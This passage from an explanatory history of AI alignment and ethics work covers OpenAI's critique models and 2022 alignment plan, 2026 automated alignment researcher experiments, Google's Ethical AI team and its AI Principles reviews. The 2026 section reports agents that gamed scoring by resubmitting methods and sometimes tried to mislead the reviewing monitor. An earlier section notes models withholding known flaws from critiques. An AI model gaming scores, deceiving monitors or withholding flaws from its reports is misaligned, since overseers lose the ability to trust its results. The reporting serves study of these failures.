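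This was still a harder test of task-splitting than the number puzzles of 2018, because people gave feedback on a real task. But summarising is unusually easy to divide, since each part is another text to summarise. Wu and colleagues left open how many other tasks people can divide this way.

### Models that criticise their own answers

The team's next idea was to have a model point out flaws for people to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models both to answer questions about a text and to criticise answers. In one example, the text is a story about "king Steve" from the video game Minecraft. An answer describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention the game.

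In the main experiment, labellers looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries of fairly long passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model that they could use, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. Labellers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries on their own and in 78% with help, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had help.

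These labellers might have accepted bad criticism. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The help was therefore real, although most of the additional flaws labellers found were minor.

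Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, which is encouraging for the idea that AI assistance can keep up with AI. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. Less encouragingly, the models appeared to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, which makes them less useful to people who rely on them to report mistakes. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap was closing as models grew.

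### The plan of August 2022

On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu brought this work together in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. The plan had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research.

InstructGPT was the main example of the first part. The three researchers did not expect human feedback alone to be enough for AGI, because it assumes people can judge a model's work accurately. If the work is too hard to judge, the model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The second part was meant to solve this problem. It included the book summaries, the critiques and a model that looked up facts on the web and supplied quotations.

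The third and most ambitious part was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and then let it work on the problem. Nobody knew a solution to alignment that would work for systems of any ability, and the researchers thought finding one was probably very difficult. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work. The researchers hoped to eventually "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research".

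They argued that such a system would only have to be about as good as people at the relevant tasks, not a general superintelligence, and that this should make it easier to align. They thought language models were especially suitable because the models had absorbed a lot about human values from the internet, did not pursue goals of their own by default, and could do much of the research as writing or programming, without unrestricted internet access. In 2022 the models were not yet capable enough.

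### Objections to automating the research

The post *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* appeared on LessWrong in December 2022. Over the next weeks, several essays about OpenAI's alignment plan linked to it, including "OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T." A commenter, apparently from OpenAI, welcomed "more critiques of our approach".

One objection is that the plan is circular, because people who need AI to solve alignment must trust that AI before they have solved it. Leike, Schulman and Wu had raised this problem themselves, writing that even the least capable models that could help might be too dangerous if not properly aligned. They answered that a narrower system should be easier to align. Leike later added that people only have to align the next generation of models, not every future system at once. This makes the problem smaller at each step, but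 a mistake in aligning one generation could pass to the next. The argument that language models are not independent agents has also weakened, since by 2026 researchers were running them as agents that search the web, write code and train other models.

The plan also assumes that judging alignment research is much easier than doing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument against relying on this assumption. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's 2018 work on debate, is a co-author. The paper argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI system doing it does not sabotage it, because much of the work consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. The system could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and its developers would then release a dangerous model while believing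 it to be safe.

The critique experiment gave OpenAI's team a partial answer, since AI assistance helped people find errors that someone had tried to hide. But those errors were in short summaries, and the person who planted each one could say whether the labellers had found it. Nobody knows in advance what the errors in a new theory of alignment are. Leike, Schulman and Wu also warned that AI assistance could amplify small biases in the assistant.

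Another objection is that a good training signal may not be the hardest part of alignment. DeepMind's work on goal misgeneralisation, published the same year, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The plan accepted that the hardest problems might lie elsewhere, but said a good signal would still be necessary. It also acknowledged that OpenAI was investing too little in robustness and interpretability, the kinds of research most likely to reveal a wrong goal, and that lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI changed abruptly.

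### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

Leike later co-led OpenAI's successor team, Superalignment, which the company announced in July 2023. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to his Foresight Institute biography, *Jan Leike*. Anthropic researchers have begun to test the third part of the 2022 plan. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, reported that AI agents had outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

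Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave each of ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking, to a group of five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

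Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. For two benchmarks, that is the square root of their product, so a method that closes 64% of one gap and 36% of the other scores 48%. An agent could not succeed by fixing only one benchmark, because a method that closed one gap completely and the other not at all would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

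The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each of those seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%.

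This comparison favoured the agents because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates how well they would do on a fresh test. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat it as a direct comparison, and they noted that researchers at leading labs might have done better. The result is good evidence that agents can search many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

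Another experiment came closer to the 2022 plan, in which AI systems help to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the test covered only the ten faults that Sonnet had been working on.

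Chen and colleagues limited their claims to faults that a benchmark or automated test can measure. They did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, and they warned that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of research, which the 2022 plan would eventually have to hand over to AI.

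A monitoring system, also based on Claude, confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported method. The researchers thought their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

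## Google's Ethical AI research team, 2017 to 2022

Google's Ethical AI team studied whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others. It was several years older than OpenAI's alignment team, which tried to make models do what their users wanted. It developed two ways of checking a system before release and advised Google's product groups. The team lost both its leaders within three months, after a dispute over a paper on large language models.

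### How the team began

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes pictures in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016. At Microsoft she had noticed that one of her systems called a pale-skinned figure a "person" but a dark-skinned one a "Black person". She went to Google to work on such problems full-time, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Wired, 2021).

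Google was interested in fairness but nervous about it. Its managers had spent months debating whether to publish the company's first paper on the subject, which came out a couple of weeks before Mitchell arrived. For her first paper at Google, she chose to study software that detects smiles, partly because people think well of smiling. She still had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

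In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell to manage them. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021) treats this as the team's founding. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg, "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous." She said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it.

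Timnit Gebru, the team's best-known member, joined in September 2018, roughly a year after it began. She had trained as an electrical engineer and was working at Microsoft when Mitchell formed the team. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services made almost no errors for white men but were highly inaccurate for Black women. Friends had told Gebru about harassment and discrimination at Google, and she took the job only after Mitchell offered to co-lead the team with her.

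The team's main task was research, although Mitchell also wanted it to influence products. It had about a dozen members and was part of Google Brain, in the Google Research division. Mitchell and Gebru had persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a senior Brain researcher, who worked under Jeff Dean. Google had several other "responsible AI" teams, but they had closer ties to the business, so the Ethical AI team was freer to choose its own subjects.

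### Model cards

At Apple, Gebru had studied a data sheet listing the properties of each electronic component before she put it into a device. At Microsoft, she and her collaborators proposed similar sheets for the data used to train AI. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to trained models.

A model card is a one- or two-page document that developers publish with a model. It has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. The main innovation was that developers should break down the results by group and by combinations of groups.

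Mitchell and her co-authors explained the need to consider combinations of traits, such as race and sex, with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

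The paper's first example is a card for a smile detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its developers test it on 100 younger women and 100 older men:

| | Younger women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| People smiling | 60 | 20 |
| Smiles the detector found | 57 | 19 |
| People not smiling | 40 | 80 |
| People it wrongly marked as smiling | 2 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The detector looks equally good for both groups. But a user who sees the verdict "smiling" wants to know how often that verdict is wrong, which is the false discovery rate:

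false discovery rate = wrong "smiling" verdicts / all "smiling" verdicts

For younger women this is 2 / 59, or about 3%. For older men it is 4 / 23, or about 17%, because fewer of them were smiling. A card that gave only the overall accuracy would not show this difference.

The real detector had a similar fault. When Mitchell and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities, its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. In the card, the researchers warned against using the detector to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had recorded how each face looked, not how the person felt.

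The same card has no results for skin type, although Gender Shades had just found large differences between light and dark skin. The photographs had no labels for skin type, so the developers could only acknowledge the gap. Cards may also leave out details of training data that companies keep confidential. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they thought it unlikely that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards.

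Their second example was a program that rates how "toxic" an online comment is. The researchers put words for different groups into the same template sentences and compared the program's performance. The first version did badly with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem users had run into after the program's release. The fifth version performed much more evenly across groups. The researchers argued that developers who routinely prepared model cards might find such faults earlier.

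Model cards were probably the team's most lasting contribution. Google Cloud adopted them, for example to show how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images, and OpenAI published one for GPT-3. Hugging Face later offered developers a guide and a tool for writing them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, reports that they moderately increased how often people downloaded a model.

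### An internal audit in five stages

A model card describes a finished model, but by then a company may have spent a lot of money on a product it should never have started. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an audit that runs alongside development. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had also co-written the model cards paper, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI. Her eight co-authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, worked at Google.

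Outsiders usually audit a system only after its release, when it may already have hurt people, and they rarely see its training data. A company's own auditors can look at everything and start earlier. Raji and her co-authors wanted these internal auditors to measure each system against the company's declared principles, and warned that the work would be "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

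"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrated its internal audit procedure with an imaginary consulting firm and two clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software that helps officials screen for child abuse.

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an excluded or dissatisfied customer. A bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or separate a family.
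2. Mapping. The auditors identify and interview the people building the system, and begin a list of ways it could fail. The booth might work badly for autistic people, or for people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The screening tool might miss a child in danger, or overwhelm staff with false alarms.
3. Artifact collection. The auditors gather the documents that the engineers should have produced, including a model card and a data sheet, and ask for any that are missing. For the booth, the data sheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training photographs belong to people aged 45 or under.
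4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail. They show the smile detector images designed to confuse it, and they give the screening tool varied profiles to find out whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely and how severe it is.
5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The booth can go ahead once the firm has trained it on more varied faces and made the smile trigger optional. The firm might delay the screening tool or cancel it.

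The auditors keep the documents in a single file, as makers of medical devices must, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

The procedure does not specify how a company should choose which systems to audit, or how close the error rates of two groups must be for a system to be acceptable. Raji and colleagues recognised that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that an audit can turn into "reputation management". The auditors can recommend cancelling a product, but its managers decide. Both clients in the paper were fictional, so it does not show that a real company would give up a profitable product because of an audit.

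### Advice to product groups

The team had some success in changing Google's products. Its members noticed that Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers, tended to use "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. One of them raised this privately with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for such safeguards herself, because product groups did not regularly assign engineers to the work.

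The most expensive advice Google accepted from the team concerned face recognition. Microsoft and Amazon sold services that customers, including the police, could use for almost anything. With the team's help, Google launched a service that recognised only public figures, and offered it only to media companies it had vetted. This is better evidence of the team's influence than a change of pronouns, because Google gave up possible revenue to competitors.

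Colleagues resisted other advice. Mitchell wanted them to call one kind of software "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", because the term was more accurate and governments might soon regulate facial recognition. She told Bloomberg that people took this seriously only after the team involved staff two levels above her.

In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. She planned to check whether Waymo's technology detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone, and how it dealt with people using wheelchairs or canes. Google's lawyers told the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results. Meetings went on for months before the study could start. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions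 to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

That aim is reasonable, since a careless claim that a car fails to detect Black pedestrians could do a lot of damage. But Waymo had already released the dataset publicly, so researchers outside Alphabet would probably have faced fewer questions. Gebru's departure interrupted the study, which later resumed on the condition that Waymo would see the results before deciding whether the team could publish them.

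Gebru described another way of getting Google's attention when she could not change something from inside. She would publish a paper, wait for people outside to take it up, and hope that this would change things at Google. A team that relied on this method would lose much of its influence if managers could stop its papers.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

By 2020 the team's leaders and their managers had little trust in each other. In late 2018 Gebru and Mitchell had told Dean that Google left women out of meetings and gave them lower positions than less qualified men. Dean promised to look into their complaints but disputed that there was a pattern. Some colleagues thought Gebru too confrontational. One told Simonite that people avoided Gebru, or certain technical subjects, for fear of an argument about race and gender.

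Google was using a language model called BERT in its search engine and building larger ones. In September 2020 the two women learned that 40 employees had met to discuss the future of the technology without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began writing a paper. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, according to Bloomberg.

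In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing research on the risks of increasingly large language models, starting with energy use, and ran no new experiments. One earlier study had estimated that training a language system produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The figure was unusually high because it included an automated search for the best design. Training an ordinary version of BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and her colleagues thought it unfair that people in places such as the Maldives would suffer from climate change for the sake of models that did not work in their languages.

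"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a huge collection of text from the internet does not represent humanity. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make this worse. One large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay and transgender people talked about their own lives.

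The researchers also doubted that anyone could find all the resulting faults afterwards. The usual tests rely on programs that measure how toxic a text is, and these have their own biases. A tester must also know in advance which groups a model might be biased against. Bender and her co-authors therefore recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document, and that they consider the environmental impact before they start.

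The title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. People naturally assume that fluent text expresses someone's intention, so they may trust a model too much or miss the prejudice in what it writes. Bender and colleagues supported the claim partly with experiments in which models did worse on tests of understanding after researchers removed accidental clues to the answers. These results are good evidence about the models of the time but cannot settle what later models understand. The paper's warnings about data and documentation do not depend on whether models understand language.

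### Two accounts of Gebru's exit

Gebru had told Dean about the paper in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults but let him share it with Gebru only by reading it aloud. According to the document, the paper was too bleak, and Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent back six pages and asked how she could revise the paper.

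The following week Gebru wrote two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could manage. She sent the other to a mailing list for women at Google Brain and their supporters, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it. In it, she advised her colleagues to look for pressure from outside the company, saying that writing more documents would tire them out and nobody would listen.

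On 2 December Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once. She wrote that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Dean told staff that she had resigned. He wrote in an email that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company had accepted her decision (The Hill, *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*). According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru replied that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday.

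The two sides largely agree on what each wrote. Gebru offered to leave, but on a later date and only if Google refused her conditions. Google ended her job immediately, also citing her email to the mailing list. "Resigned" is therefore a poor description of how she left, although her offer had given Google an opportunity to end her employment.

Dean also defended the decision about the paper, writing that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" (Fortune, 2020), including newer work on making language models use less energy. He added that Google had received it only a day before the conference deadline instead of the usual two weeks (Columbia Journalism Review). Several researchers replied that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly.

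It was fair to criticize the paper for leaving out this research, since it put so much emphasis on energy use. But authors normally answer such criticism by adding references, and Gebru had asked how to revise the paper. The conference's reviewers accepted it, and one academic who read it early called it "middle of the road". Many AI ethics researchers concluded that Google had suppressed the paper to protect a profitable technology. Others suspected rivalry with responsible AI groups that worked more closely with the product teams. Outsiders do not know who made the decision. The paper started the dispute, but managers probably ended it so quickly because of the earlier quarrels.

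More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. When the paper came out in March 2021, it had only four named authors, including Gebru and one listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell criticised Google publicly for its treatment of Gebru. She also wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google's security system detected this in January 2021, and the company locked her out of its network. It dismissed her on 19 February. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

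Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to personal accounts. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a company data rule while collecting evidence against the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have dismissed another employee for the same conduct.

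### The reorganisation under Marian Croak

The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google put most of its responsible AI teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Fortune reported that she would answer to Dean and that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. Croak, one of Google's most senior Black executives, said that the field was full of conflict over whose definition of fairness to use and that she wanted people to discuss it more diplomatically.

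Google had also finished an internal review of Gebru's exit. Dean apologized to staff for how he had handled it, and NDTV reported that the company would start grading executives on diversity goals. These steps did not restore the team's leadership. Bengio resigned in April and went to Apple, and Hanna said the remaining members were in "a holding pattern".

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew any staff or funding figures for its article *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, and Croak said only that the teams were growing. Hanna, who had left in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Her account could not cover the last few months, but Google could easily have corrected it by releasing a staff figure.

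Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, thought combining the teams had given them clearer goals and more attention from senior leaders. The teams were working on ways to automate more of the production of model cards. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the organisation whom Google had just placed on paid leave, also thought the company was heading in the right direction. But he told Tech Brew that groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to ask his organisation for an ethics review. Some did so voluntarily, especially those that heard from customers when something went wrong. The others had to be convinced that ethics would improve the product, and more staff would not have changed the fact that those who weren't convinced could go ahead without a review.

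Gebru decided to work outside the industry and raised money for the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, an independent organization modelled partly on the team she had led with Mitchell. Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, left Google to join it. No company could order the institute to withdraw a paper, but its researchers lost access to the unreleased systems and private training data that Raji's audit procedure requires.

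## Google's AI Principles and the reviews meant to enforce them

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a military contract, Google published its AI Principles and promised to judge its AI work against them. Because of this promise, product groups could ask for an ethics review. Over the next four years, Google's reviewers changed some products and stopped others, including a general facial recognition service. Google did not publish how many projects they turned down. In 2025, it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

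### Project Maven

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, some of them senior, signed an open letter against the project. They warned that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as AI Business (2018) reported. The letter eventually gathered more than 4,600 signatures, and at least 13 employees resigned, according to Thubron in *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*.

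The warning about talent was shrewd, because Google's rivals were eager to hire its machine learning researchers. By early June, Google had reportedly agreed to let the contract run out, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*.

Software that labels a vehicle in a video may help someone fire at it. The protesters thought this made Google part of the targeting. Any written rule on military AI would have to specify how directly Google was willing to contribute to the use of weapons.

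### Seven objectives and four refusals

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the Principles on 7 June 2018. They set seven objectives for AI: it should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other aims. Google called these "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It also listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy.

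| What Google ruled out | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Google could accept a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | A system with a different main purpose might still help someone choose a target |
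| Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Countries disagree about what those norms are |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights | A product with a lawful purpose can have unlawful uses |

These rules may not have excluded Project Maven. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and the protesters could have replied that it directly facilitated injury. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

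*Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018), a column in The Next Web, called the policy "broad (and useless)" and criticized Google for writing it only after doing the military work. Six months later, in its first progress report, Google explained that it had kept the Principles "intentionally high-level" so that they could adapt as technology changed. This was a fair reason, since a list of banned products would soon have been out of date, but the loose wording gave a great deal of power to the people who interpreted it, all of whom worked for Google.

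Google itself had trouble interpreting some of the words in its principles. Four years later, in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, the company acknowledged that there was often international disagreement about what counted as surveillance, and that "norms" meant different things to different people. It was still testing guidelines that told reviewers to look first at what a system would do and then at who would use it, because a contact-tracing tool might be acceptable during a pandemic but not in normal times. Reviewers would then consider safeguards, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces.

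### How a review worked

In December 2018 Google described three groups of reviewers. A central Responsible Innovation team handled daily work and first assessments. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

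The central team began with about half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021 hundreds of people across the company had some part in the work, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). A typical review went through four steps:

1. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. The reviewers also searched planned projects for risky ones.
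2. The reviewers chose the relevant principles, estimated the possible benefits and harms, and looked for similar cases. In a one-page outline, Google compared this to case law, in which judges follow earlier decisions.
3. They approved the project, asked for changes or sent it to the executives, who could stop it.
4. The team made the changes, and the decision could become a precedent.

In 2022 Google told its reviewers to measure a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood and frequency. By this measure, a small harm that happens a thousand times counts as much as a single harm a thousand times worse. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. For example, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease may make unfair mistakes, but without it some patients may go undiagnosed.

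Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, had a stricter review process. One committee reviewed its products, and another reviewed contracts for custom AI systems. All four senior executives on the second committee had to agree on a deal, so any one of them could block or escalate it.

Elsewhere the process depended more on people choosing to use it. Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that a team "can request" a review before a launch. This fits Blake Lemoine's complaint that product groups could skip an ethics review. Google reported that Search, Ads and YouTube all requested AI Principles reviews in 2022, but did not say how many of their launches went ahead without one.

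### Facial recognition

Facial recognition was an early test, because customers in several industries wanted to buy it from Google Cloud. A general service would let a customer match any face against any set of photographs, so a shop could look for known thieves and a government could identify people at a demonstration.

Cloud's product reviewers proposed that Google not sell such a service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The executive council agreed in 2018 and advised the team to build products with narrow uses instead. Google had never made the technology generally available, so it was giving up potential revenue rather than existing revenue.

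Media companies wanted to make their film and video archives searchable by the names of famous people, so Google Cloud developed Celebrity Recognition, the restricted service that the Ethical AI team also advised on. Google tested it for unfair bias and hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights. BSR warned that customers could use the service for surveillance.

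Cloud adopted BSR's recommendations, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). It defined "celebrity" narrowly, sold the service only to customers it had vetted, and limited it to professionally produced material. Celebrities could opt out, and customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use. This last rule probably did the most to prevent surveillance, because it kept customers from using the service to find ordinary people. The executive council then approved the release.

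The reviewers allowed some uses of facial recognition. During the same period they approved Face Match, which lets a Google home device recognise the members of a household. It was off by default and, after setup, matched faces on the device itself. Google limited whose faces each of the two products could recognise, which it could not have done with a general facial recognition service.

### What the published results leave out

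Google published a progress report on the Principles in most years, but it gave only rough numbers.

| Period | Reviews | What Google disclosed about the results |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Most projects fitted the Principles; Google changed some and held back features in "a small number" |
| Year to mid-2019 | "Hundreds" | Three examples, including a text-to-speech paper |
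| Mid-2019 to 2020 | "Hundreds" | Three examples, including Celebrity Recognition and Face Match |
| 2021 | No total | A pause on custom credit-scoring systems; new conditions for large language models |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Most projects could launch if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions |

The first two rows overlap, so the column can't be added up. The high approval rate could mean that the reviewers were lenient, or that they improved projects early enough to make refusal unnecessary. A refusal rate would have helped answer this, though not conclusively, and Google could have published one without revealing product secrets.

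When Google announced the three review groups, it did not name their leaders or members, as 9to5Google noted. Google also chose which cases to describe, and outsiders could not tell whether product teams had made the changes they had promised.

In some cases, Google did turn down business. In 2019, Cloud's reviewers decided against a product for judging whether people were likely to repay loans, because it might disadvantage people by race or gender. They reviewed the idea again in 2020 and reached the same decision. Cloud then rejected many customer requests for custom systems of this kind, and finally paused all such work until it could reduce the risks.

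In 2021, the executive council considered language models. It let research continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google could not launch a large language model without a full review. By the time of the 2022 report, LaMDA, Google's model for conversation, had been through eleven reviews, and Google had let outsiders try it in an experimental app.

The reviewers treated Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, with similar care. At first Google stopped it from drawing people, even in internal tests, which disappointed the testers, especially because other companies' models could do it. Google's researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether an existing program could recognise and block realistic ones. The program could, so they allowed pictures of people without realistic faces. Google still withheld Imagen from the public, partly because it tended to draw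 people with lighter skin and to match jobs to gender stereotypes.

### Nine days of an external council

In 2018, Google promised to add outside experts to its internal reviews. On 26 March 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In the founding document, Google (2019) described the council's job as considering complex challenges and offering "a diverse set of perspectives".

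ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* (2019) named the board's eight members. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the University of Bath computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company, according to NDTV (2019). Kay Coles James, also on the board, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

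Many Google employees objected to James because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. They argued that someone with her views should not advise a company on avoiding unfair treatment. Some critics also objected to appointing a drone executive so soon after Project Maven. Google defended the council by saying it needed to hear from people who disagreed. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, said he wanted the members to "question our assumptions" and set their own agenda.

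Google ended the council on 4 April. In a note added to its post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Walker's argument has some merit, since many Americans shared James's politics and Google's products affected them too. But an adviser on fairness also needs some trust from the people most likely to be treated unfairly, and Google had not secured that trust before it announced the names.

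Even if the council had survived, it would have been a weak check, because its members could only advise and it was to meet just four times in 2019. Google's own reviewers had handled more than 100 cases in their first six months, and at that rate the council would have had to cover about 50 cases per meeting to keep up. Google later hired BSR for particular questions and held regular discussions with academics and civil rights groups, which gave it outside opinions without a standing body that could embarrass it.

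### Reviews of "sensitive" research

The review process also covered research papers. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a paper on a system that could learn to imitate a new voice from much less data than usual. The system might help people who had lost their speech, but it might also help fraudsters. The reviewers let the researchers publish because the method needed better recordings than most of those on the internet and listeners could still tell the copies from real voices. Google did not release the code.

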